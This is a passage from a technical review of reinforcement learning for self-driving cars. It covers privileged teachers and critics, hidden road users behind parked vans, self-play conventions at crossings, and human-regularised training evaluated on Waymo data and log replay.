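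Such checks are weakest where messages are most useful. If only one sender can see behind the van, the waiting car has nothing to compare the sender's report with. A designer can limit the damage by letting a single unconfirmed message make the car more cautious but never less cautious. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, and a false all-clear has no effect. But a true all-clear from that sender has no effect either, so the car keeps waiting.

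## Does information that later disappears help or mislead the learner?

Few cars can receive radio messages today, so on the road a trained driving policy will lack most of the information about hidden traffic that its simulator provided. Supporters of central training expect that information to speed up learning anyway. Sceptics argue that it adds noise, or that it teaches habits that only make sense when the information is available. Whether it helps depends a good deal on how it reaches the policy, which is mainly through a teacher's actions or a critic's estimates.

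### What it costs to copy a better-informed driver

In this version of the example with the waiting car and the parked van, the van hides another car one time in five. The waiting car gets a reward of 1 for going if the road is clear and −20 if it is not. Creeping forward until it can see past the van gives a reward of 0.6 either way, because it is safe but slow.

A teacher that receives the full state goes when the road is clear and creeps when it is not, earning 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 on average. The student always gets the same observation, a van. In its training data, that observation is paired with "go" 80 per cent of the time and "creep" 20 per cent of the time. A student that reproduces this mix chooses at random in those proportions, whether or not a car is there. Going without knowing whether the road is clear earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 on average, so the student earns 0.8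 × (−3.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −2.44.

| Driver | What it does at the van | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the full state | Goes if clear, creeps if not | 0.92 |
| Best driver without the hidden fact | Always creeps | 0.60 |
| Student that copies the teacher's mix | Goes 80% of the time | −2.44 |
| Student that copies the teacher's usual action | Always goes | −3.20 |

More data would not help, because the student's training error is already as low as it can get. Repeatedly letting the student drive and having the teacher label the situations it gets into would not help either, because the teacher would still label four out of five vans "go".

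Copying does little harm when the hidden fact rarely matters. If a car is hidden with probability p, going is worth 1 − 21p, which is better than creeping as long as p is below about 1.9 per cent. At 1 per cent, the copying student earns 0.788, compared with 0.79 for the best driver who doesn't know the hidden fact.

### Giving the teacher less to work with

One remedy is to weaken the expert driver that teaches the learner. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the expert drivers commonly used in CARLA are poor teachers, and identifies three mismatches between expert and learner. The expert reacts to road users that the learner cannot see, as in the van example. It also receives the exact speeds and accelerations of other vehicles, so it can make manoeuvres that would be dangerous for a driver who has to estimate them. Finally, the learner often receives its route as a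 single target point, which leaves it unaware of complicated manoeuvres across several lanes.

Even a small error in estimating speed can matter when a learner copies an expert that knows exact speeds. An oncoming car 60 metres away at 50 kilometres an hour arrives in 4.3 seconds. An expert that knows this exactly can turn across its path with half a second to spare. A learner whose speed estimate is 10 per cent too low expects the car after 4.8 seconds, an error of about half a second, which uses up almost the whole margin.

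Nguyen and colleagues reduce the information the expert receives, make its demonstrations respect the limits of the learner's sensors, and change how the learner receives its route. The resulting driver was state of the art in CARLA when they published it. In the van example, an expert that cannot see behind the van always creeps. This lowers the expert's reward from 0.92 to 0.6, but raises the reward of a learner that copies it from −2.44 to 0.6.

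This loses some of the benefit of having a teacher, since the expert has to solve the harder problem of driving with a blocked view. The expert can still use privileged information that does no harm, such as the exact positions of visible cars, so it doesn't have to learn to read camera images.

### Guidance that fades

A student that also learns from reward can correct a misleading teacher, provided that the teacher's pull is weak enough. Suppose the student goes with probability q, and the training program subtracts a penalty λ·(q − 0.8)² for departing from the teacher's average behaviour. The student then maximises

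0.6 − 3.8·q − λ·(q − 0.8)²

where 3.8 is the gap between creeping (0.6) and going blind (−3.2). With λ = 5 the best choice is q = 0.42, and the student earns about −1. With λ below about 2.4 the reward wins outright and the student always creeps. Strong guidance is useful early, when the student can barely drive, so the difficulty is deciding when to reduce it.

In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) tried to tie the strength of the guidance to the student's uncertainty. In a simulated motorway test, a car observed itself and its four nearest neighbours. At every step, each vehicle had a 10, 25 or 50 per cent chance of being missing from the observation, and the remaining values were noisy. A teacher with the full state and a student with only its last three observations took turns driving, and a penalty like the one above pulled the student towards the teacher. Five small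 networks predicted the student's next observation, and the penalty was stronger when their predictions disagreed more.

The table gives the average return after 50,000 training steps.

| Guidance | 10% hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, latest observation only | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 |
| Constant, λ = 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 |
| Constant, λ = 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 |
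| Adjusted to uncertainty | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 |
| Steady decline from 0.5 to 0.01 | – | – | 116.5 |

The adaptive method narrowly did best when a small or moderate share of the vehicles was hidden. With half of them hidden, it came fourth out of five, behind a simple schedule that ignores uncertainty. Haklidir traces this to what the five networks predict. A hidden vehicle is a row of zeros both in their input and in the observation they have to predict, so they all learn to predict zeros, and their agreement does not indicate whether a car is there. As a result, the guidance dropped to its minimum within about 3,000 steps, in the condition where the student most needed it. Haklidir suggests having the networks predict the full state instead, but did not test this.

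The numbers are too noisy to rank the methods with confidence. Most of the results for 10 and 25 per cent come from a single run, and those for 50 per cent from three. Haklidir ran the adaptive method twice with the same settings and random seed, and it scored 98.8 once and 134.0 the other time, a difference larger than the gap between the adaptive method and the best schedule. The driver without guidance was also at a disadvantage because it had only one observation. A fairer comparison is the adaptive method restricted to one observation, which scored 108.7 at 25 per cent hiding, against 81.9 without guidance. The teacher therefore probably helped.

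The hiding was also much milder than the blind spot behind a parked van. Whether a vehicle was hidden was decided independently at every step, so even at 50 per cent a given vehicle was missing from three observations in a row only one time in eight. A student with three observations could usually fill the gap from memory. Haklidir acknowledges that this is closer to a flickering sensor than to a lasting blind spot, and expects uncertainty-based guidance to handle sudden, lasting changes in visibility better than a fixed schedule would.

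### Privileged rewards and randomly hidden inputs

Privileged facts can also enter through the reward alone. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) give a teacher and a student in CARLA the same input, a labelled bird's-eye image. At every step, the teacher's reward scores things like lane position and time to collision, computed from the simulator's exact state. The student's reward depends only on whether it completes the task safely. During training, the student's world model has to match the teacher's, but the student learns to drive from its own reward rather than by copying the teacher's actions.

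On lane-following routes that neither had driven before, the students succeeded about 23 per cent more often than their teachers, in relative terms. On new overtaking routes they succeeded up to 27 times as often. For a gain that large, the teacher must have succeeded in under 4 per cent of attempts, so it mostly reflects how badly the detailed reward had prepared the teacher for new roads. The students also beat drivers that learned from the simple reward without a teacher. This result is more telling, because it shows that knowledge of how traffic moves carried over even where the teacher's own driving did not. The failure at the van cannot occur here, because the teacher never observes more than the student.

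Another technique gives the driver the privileged fact as an input but hides it at random during training. Khanzada and Kwon describe this method, *privileged information dropout*, as a way to learn from less experience without a separate teacher. It resembles randomly deleting radio messages, except that the simulator's facts are never available on the road, where a message may still arrive. The driver therefore needs plenty of practice with the fact hidden.

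Hiding the fact during training also requires a marker for "unknown". Suppose the program instead writes "no car" whenever it hides the fact, and does so 5 per cent of the time. In every 100 visits to the van, the driver then reads "no car" about 81 times, and a car is there in one of them. That error rate of 1.2 per cent is below the 1.9 per cent at which going stops being the better choice, so the driver learns to go. On the road it reads "no car" at every van and earns −3.2. With a separate marker, it learns to creep when the fact is unknown, however often the program hides it.

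### A critic that knows about the hidden car

A critic with the teacher's knowledge does not mislead the driver at the van. If it receives the full state, it rates going 0.4 better than creeping when the road is clear and 20.6 worse when a car is hidden. As in the earlier example, the actor's weights move by the average of the two cases:

0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 20.6 = −3.8

A local critic, which never receives the hidden car's position, learns that going is worth −3.2 and creeping is worth 0.6. The difference is again −3.8, so on average both critics push the actor towards creeping equally strongly.

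The teacher has the same information as the critic but fails because its labels give only the better action, while the critic also gives the size of the loss from ignoring it. Four "go" labels therefore outweigh one "creep" label, even though ignoring the "creep" label causes a loss 50 times as large as ignoring a "go" label.

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general version of this result. They compared a central critic, which takes in every agent's history of observations and actions, with a local critic that takes in one agent's. Once both are accurate,

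Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = average of Q(h₁, …, h_N, a₁, …, a_N)

where the average runs over everything the other agents might have observed and done, given agent i's own history hᵢ and action aᵢ. The local critic does this averaging while it learns. With a central critic the averaging happens later, over many updates of the actor. The expected update is the same.

The proof assumes that the critics have fully converged under the current policies, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. It also assumes that all agents share one reward, that their policies have the same form, and that histories have a fixed maximum length. Cars do not share one reward, but the averaging works the same way for a single car's own return. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), drops the limit on history length.

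The equality undercuts the common argument that central critics teach cooperation. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions. If both pick the first, they earn 11. If one picks the first and the other the second, they lose 30. The third action always pays between 0 and 6. When both agents start by choosing at random, the first action averages −6.3 and the third is clearly better. A central critic quickly learns that the agents can earn 11, but each actor still averages over its partner's choices, so the first action still looks worse. In 50 runs with each type of critic, both agents ended up choosing the third action, which pays 5. Two cars that would both gain from a smooth zipper merge can get stuck in the same way if trying it alone usually ends badly.

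### Which critic is noisier?

The 2021 paper also proves that updates from an accurate central critic are at least as noisy as those from an accurate local one. In the van example, the local critic's signal is always −3.8. The full-state critic's signal is +0.4 four times out of five and −20.6 the rest of the time, with a standard deviation of 8.4. The actor needs many samples to average out this noise, which increases with more agents and more possible histories.

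This theorem is about actors that learn directly from the critic's value for each action. PPO learns from the gap between the actual result and the critic's estimate, and with PPO the ranking can reverse. Suppose the car currently goes half the time. The local critic estimates −1.3 at every van, so when the car goes, the gap is +2.3 if the road is clear and −18.7 if it crashes. The full-state critic estimates 0.8 on a clear road and −9.7 with a car hidden, so the gaps are +0.2 and −10.3. The gaps average −1.9 with either critic, but their standard deviation falls from 8.4 to 4.2 with the full-state critic, because its estimate is already lower when a car is hidden.

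Real critics are also never fully accurate. A local critic has to learn an average over drivers who keep changing, which is harder than learning the value of a fully described situation. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the choice is a trade-off, because central critics tend to give less biased but noisier updates than local critics.

### When the critic overlooks what the car remembers

The reassuring result at the van depends on the car making only one decision. Suppose that before it chooses, the car can edge sideways, look past the van and return to its place, for a penalty of 0.05. If it looks, it goes only when the road is clear and earns 0.92 before the penalty, whereas if it doesn't look, it creeps and earns 0.6. Looking therefore raises its reward by 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27.

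After the look, the car is back where it was, and the simulator's state does not record what the driver remembers. Suppose half the cars in training look. A critic that receives only the state gives a clear road a value of 0.8, the average of 1 for the cars that looked and 0.6 for those that did not. It gives an occupied road a value of 0.6. Its average estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, whether or not the car has looked. With this critic, looking lowers the estimated return by 0.05 and adds nothing to it, so the actor learns to stop looking.

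Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, analysed this problem for a single learner. They proved that when the driver has a memory, the value of a state alone is in general not even a well-defined quantity. It depends on which histories lead to that state, and the mix of histories changes over time. Where the value is well defined, it is still generally biased. Their correction is to give the critic both the state s and the driver's history h. In the example, this critic gives 1 to a car that has looked and has a clear road, and 0.6 in every other case. That averages 0.92 after a look and 0.6 without one, so looking gets its full credit. In general,

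V(h) = average of V(h, s) over the states s that are possible given h

so the extra input does not change the expected update.

Leaving out the history can cause a large error. Lyu and colleagues' 2024 paper analyzes a game in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. After both have heard it twice on the same side, the true value of listening once more is 19.9, but the critic that receives only the state estimates it as −18.2.

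PPO reduces the error when the benefit of looking comes soon, because it adds up several steps of actual reward, with shrinking weights, before it relies on the critic. With a weight of 0.95 per step, a common setting, a look that helps n steps later gives the actor a credit of 0.32 × 0.95ⁿ. After 40 steps the credit is 0.04, which is less than the reward lost by looking.

Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks that require an agent to gather and remember information, with 20 runs for each method. The critic that received only the state was competitive in one task, failed completely in four, settled on poor behaviour in two, and collapsed in performance partway through training in one. The critic with both state and history was among the best in all eight tasks and was the only method that solved two of them.

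They also conjecture that the true state helps, even though the history alone already defines the right target, because it is just a convenient summary of what the history implies and saves the critic from working that out from raw observations. If so, the benefit is faster learning, and a plausible state drawn at random would work as well as the true one.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives another reason. A driver's memory can fail to distinguish a road where a cyclist has just disappeared behind the van from a road that was empty all along. A critic that relies on the same memory can't tell them apart either, but learning with access to the state is less sensitive to this confusion. The proof assumes that the memory is not learned. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), there is still no detailed theory of why privileged information helps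 when it is used to train a world model or an internal representation, as in several of the driving methods.

The bias disappears when the driver has no memory and the state fixes exactly what it observes, because the state then also determines how the driver will act, and a critic given only the state has all the information it needs. Gigaflow's cars, which act on the latest observation, are close to this case. So are the StarCraft battles in which each unit observes everything within a certain radius, where Lyu and colleagues found that state-only critics did best in most scenarios. They warn that popular benchmarks are often of this type. Good results on them are weak evidence about scenes where a driver has to look for information and remember it.

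### Four critics for one drone

Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, ran the kind of comparison that driving research needs, but with small drones. A pursuer with a low-resolution camera had ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of a fleeing drone. In one arena the view was open. In the other, a wall with a gap could hide the target. Each critic received the full state, and they differed only in what else they received:

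- nothing more;
- the current camera image and the last action;
- the history, through a separate memory that the critic trains for itself;
- the pursuer's own memory, which the critic can use but not alter.

Louette and colleagues proved that giving the critic the state and the pursuer's memory is as unbiased as giving it the full history. The pursuer's past affects its future choices only through its memory, so the critic needs nothing beyond that memory and the state. This also avoids training a second memory.

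Across 20 runs per critic, the critic that shared the pursuer's memory learned faster than the one with a separate memory and matched or beat it in both arenas. The critic with only the state did equally well in the open arena and slightly worse in the one with the wall. The theory predicts a difference in that direction, but the gap was small even though the wall repeatedly hid the target. The critic with the current image failed to learn in either arena. Louette and colleagues attribute this to the image containing less information than the history. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic with only the state had even less information and learned well. The image may have made the critic harder to train.

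The proof covers one learner among opponents with fixed behaviour. It does not directly extend to self-play, where the opponents are also learning and act on their own memories.

### Central against local critics in traffic

Lyu and colleagues compared central and local critics that both used histories, running each method 20 times on a range of standard multi-agent tasks. The two performed about equally on most tasks, including a merging task. The central critic was less reliable in the two tasks most like a junction, where agents cross paths and must avoid colliding. Some of its runs never reached the solution that the local critic found consistently. In a pursuit task, it fell further behind as the map grew, probably because a larger map gives the other agents more possible histories to average over.

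The PPO comparisons by Yu and colleagues in StarCraft and by Peng and colleagues in MetaDrive had equally mixed results, and the gains Zhang and colleagues reported depended on a critic with a specially designed structure.

More recent driving results favour using privileged information as a prediction target. In MetaDrive tests by Lee and colleagues, MAPPO and their own driver, which acts without messages, both succeeded about 97 per cent of the time at a junction with eight cars. With 48 cars, MAPPO fell to 33.5 per cent and their driver to 86.6. Their method also adds an attention network and gives the critic a summary of neighbouring cars instead of the whole state, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect. In a separate test, removing only the network that reconstructs the privileged state lowered performance in most tasks. Each method had only four runs, and MAPPO's results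 with 48 cars varied greatly between runs.

### An experiment that varies only the critic's input

Settling the question for driving would require an experiment that changes only the critic's input and keeps the simulator, computing budget and cars' observations the same. The comparison by Peng and colleagues comes closest, but it stopped after about a million simulator steps, and independent learners keep improving for a thousand times as many.

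The cars would need a memory, and the simulator would have to hide vehicles behind vans and trucks for seconds at a time. Otherwise the bias that Baisero and Amato describe could hardly show up. Four critics would cover the main positions:

- one with the car's own observations and memory, as in independent PPO;
- one with the full state only;
- one with the full state and the car's own memory;
- one with the full state and the memories of all the cars, since the other drivers also act on what they remember.

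Researchers would have to tune each version with equal care and count collisions separately in scenes with and without a hidden road user, because an average over ordinary traffic would hide the difference. They would also have to compare the critics at several points in training. If the local critic catches up after 100 billion steps, privileged information saves computing time but does not produce a better driver. If a gap remains in the scenes with a hidden road user, scale alone does not replace privileged information.

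The cost is modest. A full Gigaflow run costs about 8,000 dollars at most, so a run one hundredth as long costs about 80 dollars. Twenty runs for each of the four critics would cost around 6,400 dollars, plus the extra computing for memory and blocked views. Gigaflow's cars could not yet merge reliably after a run that short, so a few full-length runs would have to follow.

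## Can drivers trained with copies of themselves share the road with people?

The driving experiments that compared critics all tested each car among copies of itself. On a real road, most other drivers are people, who took no part in the training and may expect different behavior at a junction. A better critic does not solve this, because the reward does not always determine which of several good habits the cars should adopt.

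### One crossing, two good habits

Suppose two cars arrive at an unmarked crossing at the same moment, one of them on the other's right. Each car either goes or waits. If only one goes, it earns 1 and the other earns 0.6 because waiting loses a little time. If both wait, they earn nothing. If both go, they crash and earn −20 each.

Drivers can solve this by always letting the car on the right go first, or always the car on the left. Each driver is on either side half the time, so both habits give an average reward of 0.8. When drivers with different habits meet, they both go half the time and both wait the other half, and the average reward is −10.

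| | Other driver lets the right go first | Other driver lets the left go first |
|---|---|---|
| Driver lets the right go first | 0.8 | −10 |
| Driver lets the left go first | −10 | 0.8 |

Self-play settles on one of these habits by chance. Early in training both cars go about half the time and crash a lot, so both learn to wait more often. Let q be the probability that the car on the left goes. For the car on the right, the expected reward is (1 − q) − 20q for going and 0.6q for waiting, so going is better only if q is below 1/21.6, or about 4.6 per cent. If cars on the left fall below that level first, cars on the right learn to go, and cars on the left then do best by waiting. If cars on the right fall below it first, the opposite habit forms. More training strengthens the habit, because a car that abandons it alone gets a lower reward.

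Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, define a convention as one of several possible equilibria, meaning sets of policies in which no driver gains by changing its own policy alone. Two conventions are incompatible if a mixture of drivers from both is no longer an equilibrium. They trained ten agents, each with a limited view, to reach goals in a small grid world. The agents learned to keep left in some training runs and right in others. Agents from different runs did well together if they had learned the same convention and badly if they had not.

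### Earlier evidence from cooperative games

Programs trained by self-play, without people, have beaten the best human players at Go. Go is purely competitive, so a human's mistake only helps the program. But when both players want the same thing, an unexpected action by one hurts both.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with a model of human play. Training with a varied population of agents did not solve the problem. An agent trained with a simple imitation of human players did much better, although the imitation was based on only about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The results with real people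 followed the same pattern, but less strongly.

To address this, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small sample of the existing group's behaviour to the training objective. The sample was too small to teach an agent the whole task by imitation, but it could steer self-play towards the group's convention. At the crossing, a few recordings of people letting the car on the right go first would be enough, since the agent can learn everything else through self-play.

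### Is variety among the copies enough?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues instead vary the other cars' behaviour so much that a driver cannot rely on any convention. Suppose one car in ten at the crossing goes regardless of its side. Even for a car whose turn it is, the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 for going now and 0.06 for waiting. A car that can creep forward and watch learns to base its choice on what the other car is doing. That habit should also work with people, although two very cautious drivers may both hesitate.

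Gigaflow's reward also includes terms for lane keeping, red lights and stop signs, so the cars do not have to discover these human conventions by chance. Unwritten conventions, such as who lets whom in at a merge and how small a gap is acceptable, remain an open question.

The main evidence that this approach produces human-like driving is Gigaflow's score of 0.62 in the 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which it achieved without any human driving data. It beat several models trained to imitate recordings. TerraZero, which also uses no demonstrations, scored 0.632 in the same edition, according to Wu and colleagues. These scores are less impressive in context, since road users that never move score 0.501 and the practical ceiling is 0.722. Both systems cover a little over half the range between those two scores.

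Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested whether scale alone is enough by training drivers with plain self-play for 100 billion steps. They measured how often these drivers caused collisions in 1,000 busy scenes from the Waymo data. Among cars with the same kind of policy, the rate was near zero throughout training. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, it was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

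These drivers lacked Gigaflow's varied styles, so the result is evidence against plain self-play but not against Gigaflow. Distelzweig and colleagues regard the varied styles as an effective remedy, but one that needs very long training and still requires designers to choose the range of styles. A smaller project modelled on Gigaflow had less success. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the project's cars relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

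### A penalty for departing from human habits

The alternative is to use recordings of people to choose the convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, developed a method called human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO. It has two stages:

1. A network τ learns by imitation to predict which action a human driver would take for a given observation. Its training data are 200 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving.
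2. The driving policy π learns from scratch by self-play, with an added penalty for differing from τ. The imitation network itself no longer changes.

In the second stage the program minimises

loss = (1 − λ)·(PPO loss) + λ·D(τ‖π)

where D(τ‖π) is the sum over all actions a of τ(a)·log(τ(a)/π(a)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose people on the left at the crossing wait 90 per cent of the time. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.37, and one that waits only 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of 1.76. With λ at 0.06, as in the main experiments, the larger penalty is still only about 0.1.

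A penalty of 0.1 is tiny compared with the loss of about 20 in reward from a crash, so the policy can still ignore a human habit that causes crashes. But it is enough to matter when two habits earn the same reward. The penalty has to act from the start of training, because once the cars have settled on the wrong habit, a car that changes alone will crash, and the penalty is too small to make it change.

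Cornelisse and Vinitsky could not test their drivers with people, so they used *log replay*, in which one car follows the policy and all the others follow their recorded paths. The table shows results on 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| Driver | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed people | Reached goal among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
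| Self-play only (PPO) | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty (HR-PPO) | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

Cars trained with plain self-play collided three times as often among recorded human drivers as among copies of themselves, and the penalty roughly halved that higher rate. HR-PPO still collided about as often as imitation alone, but it reached its goal far more often. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that HR-PPO cars kept more distance and drove more like the recorded drivers, which made those drivers easier to anticipate.

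These were weak drivers by 2026 standards, and the simulator was so slow that training covered only 200 scenes. Limited training therefore partly explains the large gap between driving with copies and driving with replayed people.

### A reference model that knows the whole scene

The imitation network in HR-PPO learned from half an hour of driving. *SPACeR*, from October 2025, replaces it with a much stronger model that had already learned from the Waymo recordings. This reference model predicts each road user's next short movement from the whole scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. The driving policy receives only its own car's observation. The reference influences training in two ways:

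reward = task reward + α·log π_ref(a | s)

objective = PPO objective − β·D(π‖π_ref)

The first formula is the human-likeness reward. The logarithm is −0.7 if the reference gives an action a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if the probability is 0.01. A car therefore loses reward for doing something a person would rarely do in that situation.

The second formula compares all the action probabilities at once, as HR-PPO does, but swaps the two networks. As a result, SPACeR's penalty is largest when the policy often does something that people almost never do, whereas HR-PPO's is largest when the policy rules out something that people often do.

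This reference has privileged information, but it should mislead less than the well-informed teacher in the parked-van example, because it predicts what recorded people did, and they could not see behind parked vans either.

SPACeR scored 0.741 for vehicles in the 2024 Waymo challenge. The table compares it with other methods on the same validation scenes. CAT-K is the kind of imitation model that SPACeR uses as its reference.

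| Method | Use of recorded human driving | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | Starting positions and goals | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| HR-PPO | As above, plus an imitation network | 0.716 | 0.668 | 4.4% |
| SPACeR | As above, with a large reference model instead | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | Road maps only | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
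| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 0.766 | – | 6.0% |

TerraZero uses no human reference, yet it matches SPACeR on vehicles and has far fewer collisions. This is the best evidence that careful rewards and varied traffic can replace demonstrations. For pedestrians and cyclists, the human reference still gives a clear advantage. People on foot follow fewer written rules, so their behaviour may be harder to describe in a reward.

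The KL penalty accounts for nearly all of SPACeR's improvement. Training on the task reward alone scored 0.70, adding the human-likeness reward gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. With the KL penalty, dropping the reward for reaching a goal raised the score to 0.74, and the human-likeness reward then added nothing. A likely reason the human-likeness reward doesn't help is that it is highest for the most common action. If 60 per cent of people turn left and 40 per cent turn right, a car gets the most reward by always turning left, which doesn't match the mix of choices people make.

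The reference model did not have to be very good. Training with a version about a tenth of the full size, which scored only 0.636, still produced a driver that scored 0.732.

Harmless driving can also lower the Waymo score. In one example from *SPACeR*, the simulated car went straight on and stayed on the road, but it received a low map score because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor noise makes two recorded vehicles appear to overlap, simulated cars score higher if they repeat the false collision.

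### Thirty minutes of driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured how much human driving data the HR-PPO idea needs when combined with far more self-play. They trained each driver for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained the imitation network on amounts of driving ranging from ten minutes to 30 hours, all from Waymo's own vehicles driven manually by experts.

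The researchers tested each driver in 10,000 new scenes, among copies of itself and among replayed recordings of human drivers. They counted the driver as at fault in a collision if the other vehicle was in front of its car and the car was moving towards it.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | All collisions among replayed people | At-fault collisions among replayed people | Off the road among replayed people |
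|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour (24 kilometres an hour), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent. The cars also took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, up from 38 without human data, kept larger gaps and yielded more often at junctions.

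But the cars trained with human data left the road about twice as often. The overall success rate was 96.7 per cent without human data and 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it. The human data changed the kind of failure more than the failure rate, though gently scraping a kerb is less serious than a fast collision.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human data. The simulator took its starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, even for the drivers in the row marked "None". Such records are much cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but they still reflect where people drive and where they are going.

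### Why more demonstrations did not always help

When the amount of human driving data increased from 30 minutes to 30 hours, the at-fault collision rate went from 0.7 to 0.8 per cent, a difference within the 0.3-point margins of error. The human-likeness score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving.

One reason is that self-play already teaches the cars to steer, brake and avoid collisions. The recordings of human driving are needed only to show which of several workable habits people prefer, and half an hour may contain most of that information.

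Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the imitation network is the limiting factor. Even with 30 hours of data, it completed only 67 per cent of the scenes when it drove on its own among replayed recordings of people. A network with this design may be unable to represent human driving much better, even with more data. SPACeR's higher score fits this explanation, but the two studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

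The variety of scenes in self-play mattered more than the amount of human data. With 30 minutes of demonstrations, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14 per cent for cars trained on ten scenes to 0.7 per cent for cars trained on 50,000. When scenes were scarce, extra demonstrations did harm. In a test on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, cars trained on 100 scenes caused collisions in 18 per cent of runs with 30 minutes of human data and in 24 per cent with three hours. Cornelisse and colleagues say that nobody fully understands how the properties of the imitation network affect the final driver.

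Too little human data is also a problem. The network that learned from ten minutes of driving predicted human actions poorly, and cars trained with it had more collisions in total than cars trained without human data.

### Recorded people cannot react

Because replayed cars keep to their recorded paths, some collisions in these tests are not the policy's fault. If the policy waits at the crossing longer than the original driver did, a recorded car may drive into its path where a live driver would have stopped. The rule for at-fault collisions removes some of these cases, such as being hit from behind, but not all.

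Log replay can also hide bad driving. A car that merges half a metre ahead of a recorded one is scored as collision-free, because the recorded driver neither brakes nor swerves in response. A live driver might brake or swerve and hit something else.

The test also favours cars that move when the original driver moved, since the recorded traffic left room for that driver at that moment. The human penalty trains cars to match this timing, and it cut the average error in their position along the route from 13.3 metres to 5.6. So part of the improvement in the table may come from matching the recording's timing rather than from dealing better with people.

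Results among cars that do react support this suspicion. In the 200 hardest scenes, 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions among replayed people from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the rate fell only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, and with three hours of data it was 3.6. The margins of error are about 0.4 points, so the benefit among reactive cars is uncertain. (These cars follow a formula, so they are not a good stand-in for people either.)

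Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some cars directly against replays of human drivers. Those cars had the lowest at-fault rate in the replay test, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but they did worse than the cars trained by self-play with human data when they drove among copies of themselves. A driver can therefore get the best score on the replay test by learning to handle traffic that never reacts to it.

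### Tests with live people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky say that only real driving can truly show whether a car is compatible with human drivers, but they suggest cheaper tests to run first. One is to train the same method several times from different random starts and put the resulting drivers on a road together. This would expose the problem at the crossing, because some runs would let the car on the right go first and others the car on the left. It would not reveal a habit that every run shares but people do not.

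They also suggest having people drive in virtual reality alongside the trained cars. Researchers already test agents with live players in the kitchen game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of trained agent in random order and answer questions about each one. None of the driving studies described here included a live driver, so their evidence about people comes only from recordings and simulated traffic.

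A useful driving trial would put several people and several trained cars in the same virtual traffic, without telling the people which cars are which. The cars would be trained by plain self-play, self-play with varied styles, or self-play with a human penalty. Encounters between two people would provide the baseline. If the trained cars had the same at-fault rates with live people as in the replay test, 2.1 per cent without human data and 0.6 per cent with three hours of it, researchers would need roughly 900 encounters with each kind of car to detect the difference reliably. With fifty volunteers, each person would need about 18 encounters with each kind of car, or somewhat more to allow for differences between people. Researchers could also count hard braking and near misses, which are more common than collisions and would show whether people have to compensate for the trained cars.

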